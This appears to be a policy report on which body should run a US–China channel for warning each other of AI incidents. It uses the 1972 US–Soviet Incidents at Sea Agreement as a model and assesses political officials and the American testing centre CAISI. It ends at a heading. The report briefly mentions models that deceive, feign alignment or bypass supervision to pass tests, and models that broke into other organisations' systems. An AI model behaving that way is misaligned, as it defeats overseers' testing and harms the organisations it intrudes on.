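# Who should run a protected US–China channel on AI risk?

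## What the two navies gave the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their warships and military aircraft should behave near one another on and above the high seas. It also gave each navy a way to complain to the other and had officers from both sides meet once a year to review what had gone wrong. Russia later took the Soviet Union's place, and the two navies were still holding the yearly meeting in 2017. People who want the United States and China to warn each other about accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the agreement as a model, because naval officers ran it themselves as a professional matter and kept it going through political crises. It is unclear which body, if any, could do the same for AI. The candidates are political officials, government AI institutes and regulators,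 the armed forces, scientific academies and the companies that build the models.

In this report, an AI incident occurs when an AI system malfunctions, acts outside its instructions, or is misused or stolen, and this causes or threatens serious harm. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A notification is a factual message telling the other side that an incident has happened, without admitting fault or assigning blame. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. An insulated channel is meant to keep working when the wider relationship between the two governments breaks down. A professional owner is a body that runs a channel as part of its own work, with its own staff, knowledge and reasons to keep it going.

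### Close encounters before 1972

For the first fifteen years of the Cold War, the dangerous meetings between American and Soviet forces took place mostly in the air. American aircraft took photographs and intercepted signals along the Soviet border, and for a time inside it. The United States lost more than 200 airmen on these flights, according to one account cited in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012). The Soviet navy stayed close to its own coast and seldom interfered with other ships. In the 1960s, Soviet warships began to deploy far from home, Soviet intelligence-collection ships followed the American fleet, and a large Soviet fishing fleet worked near the United States.

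Planes passed close to one another, ships bumped, and both sides made threatening runs at each other. A commentary in The Washington Times (2008) describes Soviet intelligence ships moving directly into the path of an aircraft carrier. A carrier must hold a steady course while launching or landing planes, so a small ship across its bow forces the captain to break off or risk a collision. Crews also shone searchlights onto the other side's bridge, where officers steer the ship, and rehearsed attacks on crews who could not tell a rehearsal from a real attack.

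Redden and Saunders argue that encounters at sea were more likely to spread than the earlier ones in the air, though the air incidents had killed more people. An air incident involved a few planes in a known place, and controllers on the ground commanded the pilots throughout, which left time to think. At sea, many ships from both fleets might be within reach of one another, anywhere in the world, and a clash between two of them could draw in the rest before anyone in Moscow or Washington could intervene.

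The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Moscow at first declined, though incidents fell late that year and stayed low through 1969. In 1970 the Soviet navy held an exercise called Okean, with more than 200 vessels, and harassment picked up again on both sides. In November the Soviet government accepted the American offer, to some surprise in Washington. According to Redden and Saunders, a Soviet interpreter later explained privately that the admirals worried some of their young captains lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill to operate so close to American warships far from home.

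Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says they needed only two nine-day sessions because the discussion was practical and stayed away from political attention. Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history of the subject, calls the drafting tedious and full of contradictory wants, which could also be true. The main disagreement was that the Soviets wanted the text to set fixed distances for how near a ship or plane could come, while the US Navy wanted general rules of conduct. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute recounts that the Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the matter later, but they had still not settled it 45 years later.

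### The rules and the procedure

John Warner, the civilian head of the US Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists summarises its terms. Ships must take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring where sea traffic is heavy. Surveillance ships must stay far enough away not to embarrass or endanger the vessels they are watching. Captains must use accepted international signals when manoeuvring near one another, and tell nearby ships when submarines are exercising. They may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots must approach with the greatest caution, and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

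Most of the agreement restated ordinary good seamanship. It required commanders to observe the "letter and spirit" of the existing international rules for preventing collisions, as a paper from the Japan Institute of International Affairs notes, and relied on their self-control to do so. It also supplied flag signals so that captains with no common language could tell each other what they were about to do. It did not limit how many ships or weapons either country could have.

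People who propose such a channel for other fields borrow the agreement's procedures. Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of planned activity that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides exchange information about incidents through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its country's embassy in the other's capital. Delegations meet every year to review how the agreement has worked. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one government gives notice that it is leaving, so no new political decision is needed to keep it in force.

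### A complaint from the Barents Sea

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, off the Soviet Arctic coast. The timing was bad because Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December and the Soviet navy was guarding the waters where it kept its ballistic-missile submarines. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022), by a naval historian who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the agreement, describes what happened next.

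The United States counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April. The next annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the US Navy's top uniformed officer, considered putting it off. Because of Afghanistan, officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense had already thought about postponing it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley wrote to the responsible assistant secretary of defense, recommending that he approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

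The approval never came. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and insist on renegotiating the whole agreement. He added that the annual review existed to seek redress for violations, and that the navy had violations to raise. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow, discussing the *Harlan County*.

The complaint took about a month to get from the ship to a meeting with Soviet admirals, during one of the worst stretches of the Cold War. Winkler does not report what the Soviet side did about it. In his account, senior naval officers were ready to delay the meeting and a lawyer talked the government out of it, which complicates the usual story of level-headed sailors protecting the channel from politicians. The review went ahead because it was already scheduled and because someone saw the harm in skipping it.

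The Americans did show their displeasure by declining the lavish entertainment that Soviet hosts usually provided outside the capital. The Soviet officers took this badly and kept pointing out that it was not their navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

### What running it meant in practice

The first meeting, in Washington in May 1973, set the tone for the later ones. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel's instructions to the American delegation. They were not to posture or show interest in secrets, and they were to listen as much as they talked and admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The Russians arrived without their luggage, which had missed a connection in New York. When his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, asked where it was, Weinel told him that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the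 visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man.

That meeting produced a protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. Officers who had seen a gap in the rules drafted the protocol themselves, a year after the signing of the agreement.

Later reviews corrected habits in the same way. John Lehman, who ran the US Navy under President Reagan, told reporters in 1983 that when some form of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and "those practices stopped." The Soviets objected to the way American pilots flew up alongside their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. In Lehman's examples, each navy changed how its own people operated because the other had asked. Neither Lehman in his remarks nor Winkler in his account of the *Harlan County* names a captain who was punished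 for breaking the rules, though both navies had the power to discipline captains and accounts of the agreement often assume that they did.

The number of incidents fell. Winkler describes a substantial drop over the first decade, and Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Incidents still occurred, and Bogart mentions more than 300 reportable ones since 1972, including encounters with the Chinese navy as well as the Soviet and Russian navies. Other governments thought the arrangement worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO members that signed agreements of the same kind with Moscow.

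### Strain in 1983 and 1985

On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 west of Sakhalin. The Soviet navy then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called it "a very severe challenge to the agreement." The United States protested by the method the agreement prescribes. Foley, who had backed a delay in 1980 and now commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said the Americans told the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should cut it out, "and they did." According to Kurth's recollection in Winkler, the Soviet delegation at the 1984 review talked openly about its ships' conduct and did everything it could to restore confidence.

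The second case went worse. On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson of the US Army. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then had the Soviets told that the coming review in Washington would not include the usual social events. The Soviets backed out, and the talks did not take place as scheduled. Soviet delegations had accepted modest social programs since 1980 (in 1981 their sightseeing consisted of the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in Virginia), so the loss of the social events hardly explains the withdrawal. Weinberger gave Moscow no official reason for dropping the events, but he later let it be known that he was protesting Nicholson's death, in which neither navy had any part.

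The 1983 dispute was about ships, and the navies settled it through their own procedure. In 1985 a cabinet member used the navies' meeting to make a point about a dispute that did not involve the Soviet navy. Senior US Navy officials thought the talks valuable, the newspaper noted, but that was not enough to protect them.

The agreement survived the episode. The U.S. Naval Institute article mentions breaks of several years in the meetings and a restriction Congress placed on U.S.–Russian military cooperation after Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine. Even so, delegations from the two navies met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017 for what the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) calls a "professional discussion."

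### Five tests of ownership

The naval case suggests the five tests below for a body that might run a similar channel. They are this report's own, drawn from this one history, and no treaty or school of thought prescribes them.

1. First-hand knowledge: the body's own staff see or handle the events that the channel is about, and can judge a message about them without asking another organisation what it means.
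2. A stake of its own: the body itself loses something, such as people, equipment, money or standing, when the channel fails.
3. A matching counterpart: the other country has a body that does the same kind of work at a similar level and can answer in the same terms.
4. Authority to speak and act: the body can send and answer messages under a standing permission, with no new political decision for each one, and can change the conduct of whoever caused the incident.
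5. Staying power in a crisis: the body goes on exchanging messages and holding meetings while the two governments are cutting other contacts over some unrelated dispute.

The two navies easily pass the first and third tests. Everyone in the negotiations had served in ships or aircraft like the ones under discussion, so a Soviet admiral could describe a near miss to an American one without a briefing from anyone else.

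Both navies had a stake in the agreement because a collision could kill their own sailors. The Soviet navy also had an institutional stake. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought Soviet officers valued the agreement because it set their service apart as the one that dealt directly with the US Navy. Redden and Saunders explain that this let the Soviet navy claim to be roughly the US Navy's equal, a useful claim when competing with the army and other services for resources. This motive is less noble than preventing war but possibly more dependable, because a service that gains standing from a channel has reason to defend it in budget disputes as well as in crises.

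The two navies brought good but limited authority to the channel. They could protest, answer protests and change their procedures without asking anyone, but they could not decide on their own whether the yearly meeting went ahead, as Admiral Hayward found in 1980. Staying power was the weakest of the five qualities. The channel survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner, but it broke down for a time after a Soviet sentry killed Major Arthur Nicholson in 1985.

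A single success cannot show that all five conditions are necessary, or that they are enough. The tests are a way to compare candidates on the same terms, and a candidate that fails one may be able to make up for it.

### How much the navies explain

Political leaders made the agreement possible. The first round of talks opened the same week that Washington and Moscow announced President Nixon's visit, and the coming summit gave the negotiations urgency and legitimacy, according to a review of Winkler's book on Khabarhub. The summit produced nearly a dozen agreements, and the treaties and accords on nuclear arms got most of the attention. The officers worked out the text quickly because both governments wanted agreements to sign.

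Why the agreement lasted is more disputed. According to the same review, Winkler considers two design choices essential: complaints went through naval attachés rather than foreign ministries, and the delegations had to meet every year. On this view, the agreement lasted in large part because the navies ran it.

Redden and Saunders emphasize other factors. They attribute the signing to fear of escalation, the growing similarity of the two countries' surveillance operations, and the thaw in relations in the early 1970s. They think fear of escalation probably mattered most. Surveillance mattered because once Soviet intelligence ships were working off the American coast, they were as open to harassment as American ones were off the Soviet coast, so both sides could gain from restraint. The first two conditions outlasted the thaw. In 1983 both countries still had nuclear arsenals to fear and spy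 ships to protect, which might have kept the agreement alive whoever ran it.

The evidence does not settle the matter, because nearly all of it comes from the American side. According to a review from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, Winkler interviewed almost every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. American officers inferred what the Soviet admirals wanted from the agreement from their meetings with them. Melanson's remark about prestige, for example, is plausible and fits how the Soviet delegates behaved, but it is an American's interpretation.

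The record supports the claim that naval ownership made the channel quick and frank. Officers could take a complaint from a ship to the other side's admirals in weeks, and could get a practice changed without a diplomatic negotiation. It is less certain that naval ownership also made the channel durable, because the strongest reason to keep talking was a danger that both governments already recognised. A body could therefore pass all five tests and still be left running a channel that had fallen out of use, if the two governments saw little danger in not talking.

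In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly which body would run it on its side.

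## Political officials, who hold the channel now

Diplomats, White House aides and finance officials have led the official US–China talks on AI since the talks began in 2024. On the American side, President Biden's technology policy staff led first, followed by President Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was already running the trade negotiations with China. These officials hold the new incident channel by default, because they negotiated it and neither government has publicly assigned it to anyone else.

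### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the agencies involved, the American delegation was led by the senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC) and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The NSC is the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles general relations with the United States, led the Chinese side, rather than the ministry's arms control department, which deals with some AI questions.

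China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator also attended in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the make-up of the two delegations reflected different aims. On this reading, Beijing wanted AI to be a subject, as climate once was, on which regular talks could steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American export controls on AI chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project, but both called the meeting constructive and showed interest in continuing.

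In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden left office two months later. The Geneva channel lapsed, and the envoy's position at the State Department ended too.

### Beijing and New York, 2026

Talks restarted at the presidential level when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement. Asked on Fox News whether there would be guardrails, Trump said there could be, but that it was hard to impose them while competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

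For months, it was unclear how much Washington wanted the talks. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published shortly before the September meeting, described Bessent as the expected head of the delegation but noted a conflicting report that AI would not come up at all. On 8 September Bessent rejected any pause in AI development because, he said, the Chinese would not pause. By then the subject of the talks had also shifted. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Reuters reported that Washington now wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI.

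Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China's Commerce Ministry later said that the two men, as their sides' lead officials, had held the first dialogue on AI within the mechanism for economic and trade consultations (华尔街见闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The same round, the eighth, also dealt with tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The ministry also said China would stay in close contact on follow-up work under the same mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

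Responsibility for AI talks had therefore moved to different officials in both capitals. The NSC and the State Department dealt with the Foreign Ministry in 2024, but in 2026 the Treasury secretary dealt with a vice-premier, and AI had become an item in a trade negotiation.

### The September agreement

Late on 25 September, after the summit in Washington, the White House issued a fact sheet on the results. China's State Council published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each government said there would be a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

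The two governments' statements differed slightly. The White House used "SI", for "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese text used "AI". This difference probably matters little in practice, since "SI" is Trump's preferred name for AI and his administration uses it to mean the same thing. According to the American version, the two countries had already established the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November. According to the Chinese version, they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in" November. The differences show that the two governments had not agreed on a single text, even for a few sentences.

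Neither account explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu, in written comments quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end." The 1972 naval agreement specified that complaints would go through the naval attachés.

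Each government has work to do at home before it can send a useful alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government broadcaster, that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He also thought the channel would probably need its own technical staff.

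### Shenzhen, and the missing operator

Bessent described the channel again in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert.

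Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Trump said afterwards that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but when asked what those might be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but this is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

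Public statements up to late November still named no operator. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November and that the two teams had been working out the agenda, topics and participants, again within the trade mechanism. It is the only source for the date. If it is right, the trade negotiators were still choosing the participants two months after the presidents had agreed to set up the channel.

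### The case for leaving it where it is

Political officials can reach the people who decide. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks that Trump authorized Bessent to lead, and Bessent says the president himself directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He Lifeng is a vice-premier, so a message between him and Bessent starts one step below the presidents.

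Political officials can also speak for more than one agency. The Asia Society counts at least eight American bodies with some part in governing frontier models, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency, and finds that none has overall responsibility. China divides the work among a similar number of ministries and security services. An official from any one of these bodies could report what that body knew, but could not make commitments for the others.

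Political officials' authority matters most in the case people fear most, in which an AI agent built by an American company accidentally breaks into Chinese infrastructure. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An engineer could explain what the agent had done, but only someone who spoke for the president could credibly say that the United States had not ordered it and would help to stop it.

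Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. She seems right, because a channel that ended at a testing laboratory or a regulator would lose time in those cases while officials passed the message upwards through people who had never dealt with one another.

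Sisson's argument supports a fast route to the top for the gravest incidents, but it doesn't show that a cabinet member's office should handle every message. She put accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research in a separate category from deliberate attacks, and many such accidents would be small or hard to interpret. Staff who had to interrupt a Treasury secretary to report one would have reason to wait until they were sure, and by then the warning might be late.

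Political officials also deserve credit for producing the agreement. The talks had been dormant since 2024, and the new channel followed within a week of a single weekend's meeting. The talks needed Trump's approval, which no agency could have given. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, thinks Trump had room to approve such talks because he was confident that America is ahead in AI.

### Small staffs, short tenures and the trade agenda

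Treasury has not traditionally been a major player on AI inside the US government, according to a briefing by the Asia Society, which expects that coordinating all the agencies that want to take part will stretch Bessent's small staff. The State Department's arms control bureau is an alternative, since its remit covers escalation and emerging technology, but the Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would work for testing and releasing commercial models, because so much business depends on them. Political officials in either department would have to ask someone else what an alert meant. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise–authority gap" between those who understand the models and those with the power to act.

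American officials also change jobs often. The Asia Society points to the turnover of senior staff every four years, but officials can be replaced much sooner. Its briefing, written in the summer of 2026, describes a "major power play" by the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, to take the lead on governing frontier models. By late November, after a series of technology outages, Trump had replaced the director. If that office had been running the American side of the channel, its Chinese counterparts would have had to start again with a new director two months after the agreement.

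Presidents also change their views. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant it as reassurance, but a channel that depends on the two men getting along is not insulated from changes in their relationship.

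The channel's closeness to trade bargaining may be its most serious difficulty. When Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview, he also said that Washington was tightening its limits on advanced chips. He added that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has also argued with the Commerce secretary over how many chips to sell to China. A Chinese official who had to report that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would be telling one of the people who set the penalties on China's AI industry, and might reasonably wonder whether the report would come up in the next round of talks on chips.

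Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress warned both sides against spending all their time on American complaints about "distillation" (training a model on a rival model's outputs to copy its abilities) and Chinese complaints about export controls. Trade negotiators know these disputes well and have instructions to win them, but nobody in the room has a similar reason to push for a discussion of how to word an accident report.

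### Why Geneva lapsed

The Geneva talks are the only AI channel that political officials have run and lost. The Asia Society says the talks did not survive the change of administration primarily because generalist diplomats and NSC staff ran them, rather than institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models. If so, the new channel has the same weakness.

A simpler explanation is that nobody in the new White House wanted the channel, and that it would have lapsed no matter who staffed it. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected the Trump administration to restart the talks, but it stayed "relatively lukewarm" and put its effort into chip controls.

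Talks resumed in 2026 once the president wanted them, under a Treasury secretary whose department had less background in AI than the Geneva delegation did. Since a lack of technical staff did not stop the two governments from starting again, it was probably not the main reason they had stopped. The Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental, and presents bureaucratic weakness as the reason moments of goodwill achieve so little.

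The months before the transition fit the Asia Society's view better. Biden's officials had set up the channel and said they wanted to keep it open, but they held no second round in their last eight months, perhaps partly because China was angry over chip controls. Still, the channel was already idle when the new administration arrived.

The new administration's lack of interest is the more likely cause of the lapse, and the thin staffing explains why it met so little resistance. The naval history supports this reading. In 1985 a cabinet member disrupted the navies' annual review even though professionals ran it, so technical owners would probably not have saved the Geneva channel from a White House determined to end it. They might have saved it from a lukewarm one. In 1980 the navies' review went ahead partly because the agreement required one and a lawyer saw the consequences of skipping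 it. Geneva produced no agreement that required another meeting, and when the officials who had led it left, no American institution had a reason to ask for one.

### Doubts about the relationship itself

Some sceptics think the choice of operator matters less than the limits both governments have set. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former NSC official, said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reports. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. He still sees dialogue as a useful way for each government to understand the risks and build a little confidence. If he is right, political officials may be adequate for now, because a more specialised body would have little to run.

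A harsher view is that Beijing would use the channel to extract concessions by making its cooperation on safety depend on access to chips. Some of the record fits this view, since Chinese diplomats brought up export controls in Geneva and the Commerce Ministry has placed the AI dialogue inside the mechanism that deals with tariffs. Before the September talks, a post from China's state broadcaster set two conditions: Washington should distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and it should prove that any rules bound American companies too. Many observers took these conditions to be Beijing's own. A suspicious reader could take the first as a request to drop the chip controls, but the Center for American Progress considers the same distinction a sensible place for the talks to begin.

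There is no public sign that Beijing has obtained such a bargain. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both protested. Three days later Xi met Trump anyway and asked for more coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is weak evidence, since both presidents had other reasons to want a good summit. The United States could also seek such a bargain, for example if a trade negotiator withheld a meeting on AI to get a concession on soybeans.

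### The five tests applied

Political officials lack first-hand knowledge of AI models. Bessent's and He Lifeng's staffs do not test models or see unintended behavior directly. They would learn of an incident from a company, an intelligence agency or a government laboratory, and would need help from the same organizations to judge a message from the other side.

Political officials have a stake in the channel's success, but it competes with their other priorities. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue and has promoted it in a public speech, so its failure could embarrass him. He also has to deal with tariffs, farm purchases and a trade deficit, any of which could matter more to him in a given week. Nobody at the Treasury needs an AI channel to prove the department's importance, whereas the Soviet admirals gained standing at home from dealing directly with the US Navy.

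Political officials score best on having a matching counterpart. In Geneva, American technology specialists faced Chinese regional diplomats, but Bessent and He have similar rank and access to their presidents. Each leads his government's side in a series of talks that had reached its eighth round by September. Few other bodies in the two capitals have met so regularly.

Political officials do well on only one of the two parts of the authority test. They can commit their governments in a way no agency can. But whoever runs the channel must also be able to send and answer messages under a standing permission, and for officials at this level almost any message to the other government is a political decision. On the American side, they also have limited power over whoever caused the incident, because the government examines companies' models under voluntary arrangements.

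Staying power is the hardest to judge. The Geneva channel did not last, but the trade mechanism has so far done better. It continued through the new chip rules and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November while Trump was threatening tariffs of up to 20 percent on China and other economies, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Both governments have reason to continue the trade talks because they want what the talks can give them, and the AI channel benefits from being attached to those talks.

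All of this happened in a year of three friendly summits, with a fourth expected in Miami in December. The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings would also be imposing tariffs on each other's countries.

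## AI safety institutes and civilian regulators

A trade negotiator who received word of an AI incident would need someone to explain it. In either capital, that person would probably work at an institute that tests AI models, and there is a good case for having such people run the channel from the start. They work directly with the models, as naval officers worked with ships, and their counterparts abroad do much the same job.

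An evaluation of an AI model is usually a set of tasks that test what the model can do and which requests it will carry out. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, an evaluation it built with the American government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

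Testers in China would understand that result without a briefing. Several Chinese institutions also run evaluations, including some on whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Testers in both countries also face a shared problem. Developers have reported models that deceive, feign agreement with human values or bypass supervision, and such a model might pass a test it should have failed. A tester who caught a model doing this could share useful information with testers in either country.

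Testers would also have business to discuss in years when nothing went wrong, because these institutes work daily on the testing methods that Bessent expects the two sides to compare. The two navies met every year whether or not there had been a serious incident, so their officers knew one another when one occurred. Paul Triolo, a consultant who thinks the channel needs its own technical staff, told VOA that the staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

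The idea has support in both countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. In Washington, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommended making the government's testing centre the lead agency on AI risks and discussing real-time incident response with foreign governments, including adversaries.

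### CAISI, the American candidate

The testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains, and the centre has since taken its current name.

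CAISI has agreements with five companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The other three date from May 2026 and cover both research and testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff can also examine models after release. Companies may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are useful because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it.

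The Asia Society judges that these arrangements have given CAISI more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. But the arrangements are all voluntary, and CAISI is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model or block its release. After an incident, it could ask a company for records and recommend a remedy, but it could not require either.

CAISI also lost two heads in 2026. In April, the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

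In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the senator raised the reports with White House officials Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's director of science and technology policy. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

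The June order set up classified testing of models' hacking abilities, but the extent of CAISI's role is unclear. Axios' *AI+ Government* found no mention of CAISI in the order, while the Asia Society describes security agencies leading the tests in coordination with CAISI. Neither source describes CAISI as leading them.

The White House has since sought closer control of the centre. In October it planned to bring three senior CAISI officials into the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while others feared political interference with its findings. Both could happen. Staff who work near the president's advisers can get answers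 quickly, but they also depend on those advisers, and by late November Trump had replaced one of them, Cairncross.

CAISI could certainly use more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

### CnAISDA and the Chinese laboratories

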